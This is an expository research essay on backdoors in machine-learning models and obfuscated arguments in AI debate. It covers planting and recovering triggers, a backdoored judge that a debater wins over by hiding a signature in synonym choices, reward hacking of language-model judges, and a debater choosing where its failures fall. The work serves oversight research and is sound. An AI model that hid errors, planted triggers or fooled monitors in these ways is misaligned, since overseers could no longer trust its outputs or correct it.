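The lemma assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which may be the hardest thing for a real defender to get. Suppose a poisoner's trigger is a password of 20 random letters. Anyone who sees a few labelled triggers can spot the password, but there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, so a defender who only tries out inputs has almost no chance of finding it. Kaneko names red teaming (deliberately looking for bad behaviour) and investigations after an incident as sources of triggers, but by the time of an incident someone has already used the backdoor.

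A defender who has the weights can also search for triggers. Kaneko used Piccolo, a published search method, to propose likely triggers for the backdoored models, and labelled each one by whether the model gave the hostile answer. For rules with one or two strings, these labels were as good as true ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach a 5% error even with 10,000 examples. The defenders had the same training as before, so the difficulty came entirely from getting good examples.

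Recovering a rule is a different task from noticing that one exists. Kaneko's results cover only recovery, not detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger, or removing the behaviour. With the cosine-feature backdoor, one altered application is enough to recover the key, but inspecting the weights doesn't reveal that the backdoor exists. The lemma doesn't settle whether poisoning can produce a model that is likewise easy to explain after an incident but passes every inspection before it.

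Learning theory's limits on the attacker are firmer, since they don't depend on what the defender has seen. The strong cryptographic backdoors all need an adversary who sets the weights (as Snoogle does with its signature check), chooses the random numbers (as it does with the cosine features), or picks the whole function (as in the runtime game). An adversary who only supplies labels can't plant any of them unless the backdoor's rule is learnable from examples.

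Real poisoners often write entire documents, though, and the lemma covers them only if the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. With the hard key, the label of an input with a single nonzero number depends on only one of the 16 weights. A poisoner might use many such inputs to teach the model the weights one at a time, and the model might then apply them all to ordinary inputs. Kaneko's definition excludes this strategy and he didn't test it, so it remains unclear how much a poisoner gains by choosing the inputs as well as the labels.

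## Results on hidden errors in debate

The first evidence that a debater can hide an error in an argument came from debates about physics problems that Barnes and Christiano ran between people in 2020. The judges had to be attentive but unable to solve the problems themselves. The first judges, who were online workers, often judged badly, so Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

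They also changed the rules when dishonest debaters found unfair ways to win:

- Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so each side had to state its argument as a list of claims. The other side could object, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim.
- They used vague words and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point had to explain what the words meant.
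- They claimed too much certainty. If the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%, the dishonest one looks better 98% of the time. A new scoring rule made overconfidence expensive.

### The argument that no rule stopped

One tactic, the obfuscated argument, still worked after all these changes. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that supports his answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The subclaim should be probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. He then defends the subclaim in the same way, and repeats this many times. He ends up either defending something true or with many false claims from which he can easily argue for a false conclusion.

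They published three such arguments, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions whose answers together imply the wrong solution. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every question, because it was unclear at the early branches which half of the tree contained the mistake.

The rules require the honest debater to point to one step. He can only guess which step contains the error, so the judge will probably find nothing wrong with the one he picks. If he instead claims that there is an error somewhere, a dishonest debater can make the same claim about a long honest argument, and the judge would see nearly the same thing in both cases.

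Honest arguments about these problems were also long. One had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. On the claims that the judge could check, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, a level of confidence that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

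This evidence is observational. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, but they don't give win rates or say how many questions or debates there were. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The study shows that skilled people can build these arguments in ordinary language, but not how often the arguments would defeat a strong opponent.

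### A false claim about factors

This is a recursive debate because each round deals with only one part of the argument. Choosing between two halves 20 times narrows an argument with about a million final claims down to one, but the honest debater has to get all 20 choices right.

Suppose Alice claims that 4,331 is prime. Bob can quickly tell that it isn't. If an odd number N is prime, 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For 4,331 the remainder is 3,098, which Bob can work out with about a dozen squarings. This shows that 4,331 has factors other than 1 and itself, without showing what they are.

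Any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 65.8 here. Alice therefore claims that 4,331 has no factor from 2 to 65, and splits this range in half whenever Bob disputes it. To win, Bob has to choose as follows:

| Alice's two claims: no factor in | Bob must dispute |
|---|---|
| 2–33 and 34–65 | 34–65 |
| 34–49 and 50–65 | 50–65 |
| 50–57 and 58–65 | 58–65 |
| 58–61 and 62–65 | 58–61 |
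| 58–59 and 60–61 | 60–61 |
| 60 and 61 | 61 |

The judge then divides 4,331 by 61, gets exactly 71, and rules for Bob. But if Bob disputes the wrong range even once, every claim Alice makes from then on is true. If Bob chose ranges at random, he would win one time in 64.

Bob can avoid this by testing the 18 primes up to 65. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Its smaller factor could be anywhere up to about 2¹⁰²⁴, so the debate takes around 1,024 rounds, and random choices succeed about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates. Always choosing the right range would lead Bob to the factor, so it is as hard as factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Alice can't factor it either, but she doesn't need to, because she can split a range without knowing what is in it.

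Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so his failure to name one proves nothing. Their physics arguments didn't have such an obvious warning sign.

Bob might also try to show that Alice is bluffing. He could multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in some range. If she confidently gives the wrong answer, he can prove the mistake. But she could say that she doesn't know, and Bob would then have to convince the judge that his problem and the one under debate are equally hard. For some problems he couldn't make a solved example. A good cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles any input into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find an input that gives all zeros.

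The trick doesn't depend on number theory. Barnes and Christiano also describe a version in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice takes any statement A whose truth neither side knows, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. She can split each in the same way, using a new unknown statement each time:

- "A" becomes "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A".
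- "If A, then F" becomes two similar claims with an unknown statement C.

Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false. If A, B and C are each 50% likely to be true, each of the four claims is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and one is false. Alice has done hardly any work, and she doesn't know which claim is false.

### What the original theory assumed

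Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have enough computing power to know which half of every argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

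*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises the same framing. An AI system, however capable, is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, so the paper proposes that research on supervision start from what a system can learn.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed the need for unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the liar uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge. This rules out obfuscation but loses the main advantage of recursive debate, that debaters can leave most of the argument unwritten.

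### Letting the honest side be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the recursion and changed Bob's job. Alice, the prover, has to show where Bob is wrong. Bob, the estimator, only has to state sensible probabilities. Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Each round then has five steps:

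1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule that both sides accepted beforehand turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule gives the answer that it implies.
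5. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round, where Bob has to defend the probability he has just given it.

Alice's payoff in round k is

ρ^(−k) · a · (v − p).

Here a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise, v is the implied answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and p is Bob's earlier probability. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rounds count down from d to 0, and ρ is at least 1, so the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces the random draw. Alice also receives ρ^(−(d+1)) at the start if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

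If Bob can't factor 4,331, he can still say that it has one factor somewhere between 2 and 65 and treat every number as equally likely. He gives "no factor from 2 to 33" a probability of 1/2. As Alice narrows the range, his probability rises to 3/4, 7/8 and finally 63/64. His estimates agree with one another, so Alice gains nothing on average before the last round. There, if she has said "too low", she gains 1/64 when the number isn't a factor and loses 63/64 when it is. If she has no idea where the factor is, her average gain is

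(63/64 · 1/64) − (1/64 · 63/64) = 0.

Bob has to know as much as Alice. If she notices that 4,331 is odd and steers the debate to the number 2, she collects 1/64 without any risk, unless Bob has also noticed and given that claim a probability of 1. The proof of the protocol therefore mainly shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth.

### The stability condition

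The same rules can hurt an honest Alice. The number 4,327 is prime, but if she argues for this by splitting ranges, a dishonest Bob can claim that it is composite and give the same probabilities as before. His error on the last number is only 1/64. For a number the size of RSA-2048, it would be about 1 in 10³⁰⁸, so Alice would win by a margin far too small to train on. She needs a different argument, such as one from the known methods for writing short proofs of primality.

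Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such fragile arguments with a condition called ρ-stability. Take any way of getting the subclaims wrong in which each individual answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if the combined answer is then wrong with a probability of at most ρε, whatever ε is. A small ρ means that small errors in the evidence can do little harm to the conclusion. With 99 subclaims:

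| What the claim requires | Fewest errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be true, and they are | 1 | 99 |
| A majority must be true, and 50 are | 1 | 50 |
| A majority must be true, and 66 are | 17 | 3.9 |

In the last case, overturning 17 of the 66 true subclaims at random makes each of them wrong about 26% of the time and the majority wrong every time, which is about 3.9 times as often. Such claims are common when people weigh many studies or pieces of testimony. In a mathematical proof, one false step can invalidate the whole proof.

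### What the theorem promises

The theorem covers questions for which both a "yes" and a "no" have proofs that a machine can check in polynomial time with the help of human judgments. It has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, on all but a fraction γ of questions, Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, and that on all but a fraction γ her splits are ρ-stable. She then has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions.
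- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most (the fraction of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. He needs a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of the question, and each gate may call on Alice's own abilities.

An Alice who is right 80% of the time can therefore earn at most about 80% of what a fully honest Alice would get. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a false claim can't win on average even when the argument is unstable, though a true claim can lose. A second theorem concerns a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses the best reply. If, on nearly all questions, Alice has the assumed abilities and the stability condition holds, then in every approximate equilibrium she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where η = ε/ρ^(d+1).

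The bound allows Bob a lot of computation. Suppose each claim rests on a majority of three subclaims that are all true, so that ρ is 1.5, and the debate has ten levels and a question of 1,000 bits. For Alice to be right 95% of the time, the formula allows Bob a circuit of about 10¹⁶ gates, ignoring a constant factor, although the complete argument has only 59,049 final claims. A much smaller circuit might be enough, but the proof shows savings only for far larger arguments. The factor 2^(3q) also means that q must stay small, so Alice can't present 99 studies at once.

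The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It builds him step by step through a procedure that requires the true answers, which only exponential computation could supply. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. The July 2026 revision reports that an earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and that the revision's three new authors found and fixed the error.

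In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the forum post that announced the protocol, Barnes admired the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original worry was that nobody could tell long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and the protocol handles this by rejecting both.

### Sampling in place of searching

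*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which shares four authors with the revised paper, gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ for her split, and she loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim until the judge checks the last one.

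Suppose Alice falsely claims that a majority of 99 studies support a drug, and says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 must not support it, so Bob has about a 26% chance of picking one of them without knowing anything about the studies. In general, a debate with d levels catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With three such levels this is about 1 in 58, so around 270 debates catch her 99% of the time, while the complete argument has 970,299 final claims. Honesty is the best strategy for both Alice and Bob, whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. But an honest Alice again loses on some true claims, for example when exactly 50 of the 99 studies support the drug.

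The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better. A checker who sees the complete tree of claims, but can learn what the judge thinks only by asking, needs at least 0.98 · ρ^d questions to be right 99% of the time. If all 99 subclaims must be true at each of three levels, that is about 951,000 of the 970,299 final claims. Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020 that people could trust only arguments that are small enough, or robust enough, for random checks to find a flaw. The paper proves this for recursive debates in which human judgment is a black box.

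Bob might get around the lower bound by using his own ability to solve subclaims, which the bound doesn't take into account. Researchers could also try to relax the black-box assumption, although treating human judgment as a program whose code one can read seems implausible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate only the claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

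### Tests with language models

Most recent experiments test whether debate helps at all, which is an easier question than whether it exposes hidden flaws. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case to the judge. On code, logic and mathematics, debate did better only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of ability.

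*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind) describes training a model on competition mathematics with another language model as judge. When the judge scored solutions directly, its scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to fool it. Adding a second model to criticise each solution recovered about 45% of the gap between that peak and the accuracy reached by training on the correct answers. But the critic also learned to fool the judge, using bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of its visible criticism, accuracy collapsed. The limit may also exclude some substantial objections. These debates involved no recursive splitting, so they don't show what happens when the critic can't find the error.

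In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a version of the prover-estimator protocol, using questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator were Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and its prover barely changed during training. Larger versions did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 training steps. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

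Guan and Hou call the failure structural, but they also list small models and shallow debates among its likely causes, and their results don't show which explanation is right. They also departed from the theory by training the estimator to match another model's verdicts on the subclaims instead of giving it the protocol's payoff. They say their results don't refute the theory. They didn't test obfuscation, but they propose doing so with deep trees of claims that contain deliberately hidden flaws, once the models can learn the simpler game.

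## Whether the backdoor result carries over to debate arguments

The backdoor theorems apply directly to one kind of debate, over whether somebody planted a backdoor in a given network. Suppose the bank has Snoogle's model with all its weights. Alice argues that the model is clean, Bob argues that it has a backdoor, and a judge decides between them. All three are computationally efficient, and none of them holds the backdoor key.

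### The debate as an auditor

The whole debate is then a single algorithm that takes a network, runs Alice, Bob and the judge in turn, and outputs the judge's verdict. Efficient procedures that exchange a reasonable number of messages are still efficient when combined, so the white-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers the debate. If the lattice assumption holds, the debate can tell planted networks from clean ones at most negligibly better than chance. A debate that clears 98% of clean networks also clears 98% of planted ones, give or take a negligible difference. If the bank thought there was a 1% chance that the seller was cheating before the debate, it should still think so afterwards, whoever won.

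Changing the rules doesn't help. Longer debates, extra debaters and computer tools all keep the procedure efficient. Practice doesn't help either. Anyone can run the planting algorithm, so a developer could have Bob practise on a million networks, half of them planted, and tell him the truth after each debate. But that training is also a polynomial-time computation, so the theorem covers it together with the debate. A human judge is the only part that isn't a program. If debates with human judges could expose these backdoors, though, the same debates would solve lattice problems, and there is no reason to think that people have a talent for those. (Debaters might still expose a backdoor in a network as small as the ones that Collins and colleagues built.)

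A debate between efficient parties about whether a suspicious input is a trigger can fail. Such a debate is an efficient defender, and *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* shows that no efficient defender can protect every polynomial-size program if the paper's cryptographic assumptions hold.

The backdoor may also be in the judge. A language model that reads a transcript and names the winner is a classifier, and the signature backdoor works on any classifier. If the bank buys its judge from Snoogle and can only query it, a debater with the signing key can win any debate by including a valid signature in its statements. The debater could encode an Ed25519 signature by choosing between two synonyms 512 times, provided the hidden verifier can decode the choices. The judge would decide all other debates exactly as it did before Snoogle tampered with it.

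### When the honest side can still win

Bob wins easily if he holds the key. With the collision backdoor, he reveals the secret pattern z, and the judge checks it by running the network twice, as Bogdanov and colleagues propose for proving ownership. With the signature backdoor, the judge can name any application and Bob can return a trigger for it. He can repeat this as often as the judge likes without revealing the signing key.

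Bob might have the key if Snoogle used an AI system to plant the backdoor and both debaters are copies of that system. Barnes and Christiano's goal for debate is to learn anything the model knows, which here would include the backdoor. The copy playing Bob can win by revealing the key, unless the copies collude or the system kept no memory of it. Alice has no comparable way to prove that a network is clean, so if Bob produces no key, the judge learns only that he doesn't have one.

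Bob can also win without a key if planting the backdoor leaves a visible circuit in the weights, as the signature backdoor does. He can point to the neurons that check signatures and the switch that overrides the classifier. In a scheme such as Ed25519, every well-formed verification key has a matching signing key, which can sign any message. A trigger therefore exists for every application, even though Bob can't produce one, just as someone can prove a number composite without finding a factor. The judge can test his description by putting her own verification key into a copy of the circuit and using the matching signing key to trigger it.

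This works only if Bob can show that the verifier accepts something. In the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues, the backdoor is active only if a stored string R came from a pseudorandom generator. Even if Bob removed the obfuscation and read R, Alice could reply that R is just random and that the circuit does nothing. No efficient debate could settle whether she was right, however suspicious the circuit looked.

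Statistical undetectability is worse for Bob, because extra computing power doesn't help him. The original theory of debate gives him unlimited power, so he could expose the cosine-feature backdoor by searching for the secret direction and showing the judge the bands. But against the collision backdoor, with a million inputs compressed to a hundred numbers, the verdict would still be correct only about 50.5% of the time. The key would also no longer be proof, since an unlimited Bob could find a pattern like z in a clean network and present it as evidence of fraud. The weights contain almost no evidence of the backdoor, so the debaters would have to argue from other evidence, such as who drew the random numbers.

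### Looking for a trigger by halves

A signature backdoor also produces an obfuscated argument of the kind that Barnes and Christiano illustrated with factoring. Suppose a model's 256-bit input consists of 127 bits of ordinary data w, a bit y that sets the answer, and a 128-bit signature. (Signatures in common use are longer.) To keep the counting simple, suppose also that the original classifier uses only w and that each message has exactly one valid signature.

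Bob has read the weights and seen the verifier, so he knows that the backdoored model and the original disagree somewhere. Alice claims that they agree on all 2²⁵⁶ inputs. She splits the inputs by their first bit and claims that the models agree on each half. Bob disputes one half, and Alice splits it by the second bit. They continue this way until a single input remains after 256 rounds. The judge runs both models on that input and compares the answers.

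If Bob chooses blindly, he reaches any given trigger with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. But the models disagree on many inputs. For every w, they disagree on exactly one input, the one with the y that contradicts the original answer and the valid signature for that message. There are therefore 2¹²⁷ disagreements, and a blind Bob reaches one of them with probability 2⁻¹²⁹.

Bob can do slightly better by reasoning about his choices. In the first 127 rounds, both of Alice's claims are false because there is a disagreement for every w, so either choice is correct. In round 128, he picks the y that contradicts the original answer. After that, only one of the two halves contains the disagreement, and the correct choices are the successive bits of the signature. Guessing all 128 bits succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ debates.

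No efficient Bob can do much better when signatures are long enough for the scheme to be secure. Whenever he won, the final input would end in a signature that the key's owner never issued, so anyone could use him to forge signatures, just as with an auditor who only sends queries. Alice only has to claim agreement every time, so her lie takes no effort or knowledge, while refuting it by this route is as hard as forging a signature.

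If the model were clean, an honest Alice would make the same claims, and the judge would again see 256 rounds end in agreement. Prover-estimator debate would keep the false claim from winning on average, but it wouldn't reliably reward the true claim, because a single disagreement among 2²⁵⁶ inputs would overturn that claim. Bob's best move is to stop halving the inputs and argue from the visible circuit.

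### What there is to imitate

The example is an argument about a network, but most debates would be about other subjects. Whether an argument about one of them, with a flaw planted in it, resembles a backdoored model depends partly on the material the flaw is hidden in.

A backdoored network can be compared with a well-defined distribution, the networks that honest training produces. Debate arguments have no such reference, and nobody can say how often an honest expert would produce a particular tree of claims. Barnes and Christiano require only that each sub-claim sound like something an honest debater would say. They considered whether an obfuscated argument could be detected because it doesn't match how the debater actually reached the conclusion. But an honest expert often has to justify an intuition with steps he didn't use to reach it, so his argument can fail the same test.

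The two definitions also differ in who is fooled. No efficient auditor can detect an undetectable backdoor. In an obfuscated argument, only the judge is fooled. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the error or give a reason that the judge can follow. The cosine-feature backdoor is therefore a poor model of an obfuscated argument. The signature backdoor is a much better model when the auditor has the weights, because the auditor can then notice the flaw but can't trigger it.

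So a theorem about obfuscated arguments would only have to show that nobody can efficiently turn the knowledge that an argument is wrong into evidence that a weaker judge accepts, not that nobody can tell true conclusions from false ones. The halving example proves this for one way of arguing, but Bob can succeed another way, by appealing to the circuit.

### What the planter knows

Snoogle needs a key that nobody else has to use its backdoor. An obfuscating debater is better off without such secret knowledge, and Barnes and Christiano's recipe leaves her not knowing which of her sub-claims are false. She only needs the judge to accept the conclusion, and nobody has to activate anything afterwards.

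This difference between backdoors and obfuscated arguments does not always hold. If Snoogle planted a signature backdoor and deleted the signing key, it would be no better able than Bob to find a trigger. A debater could also make an obfuscated argument whose flaw she can locate, by multiplying two secret primes and arguing that the product is prime.

Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination rule lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what was said later. If the copy knows where the flaw is, it has to keep lying about it without contradicting itself, but if it doesn't know, it can truthfully say that it isn't certain of any step. An honest debater would say the same about a long argument. A finished network has no such copy to question about its origin, and the people at Snoogle can refuse to answer.

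However, planted backdoors could help the examiner. In a debate about whether a cosine-feature network is clean, Bob can build some networks with backdoors and some without, keep the keys, and show the networks to a fresh copy of Alice. If she confidently calls a backdoored one clean, he produces the key. She can't single out the test networks, because no efficient procedure can tell them from the network under debate. If she says she doesn't know, the judge can ask why she was so sure in the debate. With factoring, Bob had to persuade the judge that his test problem was as hard as the real one, but here he can cite the theorem. This argument is an inference from the definitions, and it depends on having a known distribution from which to draw the tests, which arguments about icebergs lack.

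Someone who knows of a flaw may want to prove that it exists without revealing it. For a network, this is possible in principle with the kind of zero-knowledge proof that Bogdanov and colleagues suggest for z. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that this fails in general when the check has to consult something outside the computation, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test, and that adding an opponent, as debate does, doesn't help. A debater who has found the bad step in an argument that rests on human judgement may therefore be unable to prove the flaw without showing the step.

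### Where the damage falls

A backdoored classifier is right on almost every input and does harm only on inputs that somebody altered on purpose. An obfuscated argument may have only one false step among a thousand and still reach a wrong conclusion. Held-out applications can assure the bank that its model is right on average, and spot checks can assure the judge of the same about the argument's steps. The bank can still use such a model, but the judge gains almost nothing from this assurance, because one false step ruins the argument.

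Being correct on average is enough only for arguments that can tolerate a few errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call these arguments stable. Recovering the right answer from a model's behaviour on random inputs requires the correct answers to follow an algebraic pattern, so that method doesn't carry over to ordinary arguments.

Controlling how the object is made carries over better to debate. The bank can demand proof of how Snoogle trained the model and drew its random numbers. Chiesa and colleagues propose something similar for computations that depend on outside answers. Whoever answers the questions, such as a physician or a laboratory, signs each answer digitally. An AI system can then give a short proof that the whole computation came out as claimed, without needing an honest opponent or a stable argument. But someone still has to answer and sign every question in the computation,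 so for an argument with a million final claims, the method saves the verifier's time but not the time of the people who answer.

Rare failures by the debaters themselves also matter. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that researches risks from advanced AI, acknowledges in its alignment team's research agenda that solving the obfuscated-arguments problem would usually guarantee success in only 1 − ε of cases. Learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly spread, but UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a model advanced enough to choose where they fall. With an ε of 0.001 and a million debates, there would be about a thousand failures, and a debater that controlled them could save them for the most important decisions. Such a debater would behave like a backdoored model, and its good average record wouldn't reveal the problem.

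### The case that errors are cheap to hide

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, some false claims have arguments that take almost no effort to write and whose errors nobody can feasibly find. The 256-bit example is one such case.

The proof by Chiesa and colleagues contains another hidden flaw, which doesn't need a cryptographic assumption. They describe a table with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, filled with random bits. In their simplified drug-discovery example, each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means that the molecule passed. The question is whether any molecule passes every test. Suppose Alice says that none does, but somebody has secretly set one row to zeros. With 100 tests, Bob could look up a billion billion results and still have less than one chance in a trillion of touching that row. The flaw is in a body of outside judgements rather than in a network's weights.

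People will ask AI systems whether a program has a security hole or whether another model ever behaves dangerously, and a single instance makes the answer "no" false. If someone has used cryptography to plant that instance, the backdoor proofs apply to the program or model under debate, whatever language the debaters use.

Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, are concerned with flaws of this sort in open-ended work. A misaligned AI could write code or give research advice that passes every check but leaves an opening for a later attack. They don't try to find the flaw. They assume that near every bad output there is a good one that looks about equally good to the overseers, for instance the same program with the hole removed, and they propose a game around that assumption:

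1. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some outputs as evil.
2. Alice, who hasn't seen the test, produces an output.
3. Alice wins if the output passes. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and passes.

Alice does best by spreading her outputs over all the good-looking solutions, which leaves her little room to keep choosing the ones that serve a hidden purpose. Pfau and Irving's assumption implies that, with unlimited computing power, at least half of her outputs are good. They are unsure whether the game works with limited computing power. A commenter on the post objected that the game might push an otherwise well-behaved Alice into producing evil outputs half the time. The reply was that harmful outputs are probably rare among those that score well, so a random choice would seldom be harmful.

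The same discussion describes a limit of debate. A critic can expose a subtle flaw if people would recognise it when it is pointed out, but some flaws may be too subtle for people to recognise even with the best explanation. Finding Snoogle's trigger is hard, but checking it takes one run of each model. By contrast, Bob couldn't expose a flaw that the judge can't recognise, even if he knew exactly where it was.

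### The case that the theorems stop at networks

No theorem covers arguments in ordinary language. The hardness in the proofs comes from objects with random structure, such as keys, Gaussian weights or tables of independent bits, and most subjects of debate are more regular than that. For example, molecules with similar structures often behave similarly in the laboratory, so a real Bob would have clues that a random table doesn't provide. The honest side can also choose how to argue, such as by using a short primality test in the factoring example.

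The positive theorems about debate don't cover arguments in ordinary language either. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, notes that most real computations have at least one fragile step, such as working out what the question means before weighing the evidence. The prover-estimator theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows which parts are fragile, and UK AISI calls this assumption unrealistic for natural-language debates.

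The list treats debate and backdoors as separate problems, and UK AISI doesn't claim that a result about one settles the other, but one of the list's questions is relevant to both. Researchers may come to understand a model as a small circuit that calls on many heuristics they don't fully understand. Most encryption needs large circuits, so UK AISI asks whether the known hardness results for detecting backdoors would change if the circuit had to be small. If hiding a backdoor needs a large circuit, a flaw might also be harder to hide in an argument with a simple overall structure. This is an analogy and would still need a proof.

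The remaining objection is that Snoogle can choose any weights, whereas a debater learns its habits from rewards. An attacker who can only poison labels can't install a rule that is infeasible to learn, and ordinary training may be similarly unable to build cryptography into a model. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* notes that the white-box backdoor of 2022 needs a network with special algebraic structure, and asks whether a method could work with less imposed structure. On the related problem of models that hide messages in their text, it notes that strong methods usually need circuits much deeper than a language model's, so it is unclear whether a network could learn such a circuit or whether gradient descent would favour it. But it also cites experiments in which models developed ciphers without being asked to.

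ARC, which models the training process itself as the attacker, explains why this question is hard to settle by theory. An attacker without constraints always wins, and any constraint a researcher adds may not match what training can do.

The objection is much stronger for networks than for arguments. A debater can obfuscate without learning a cipher, as people did in 2020 with plain sentences about icebergs and train tracks. A system rewarded for winning debates has a direct incentive to find the same method. One reply to Barnes and Christiano's post suggests that machine-learning models might be able to use this strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it. A debater that can run programs could also generate keys and build a planted model with ordinary software, without any cryptography in its own weights.

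For ordinary questions, the difficulty of learning cryptography is a weak reason to expect hidden errors to be rare. A better reason would be evidence that the honest side can usually make a sturdier argument. Such an argument would rely on several independent lines of evidence, or match what the debaters know well enough for them to spot a bad step. The honest side often seemed to lack such an argument in the physics debates, but those debates involved a small group of people and a single subject.
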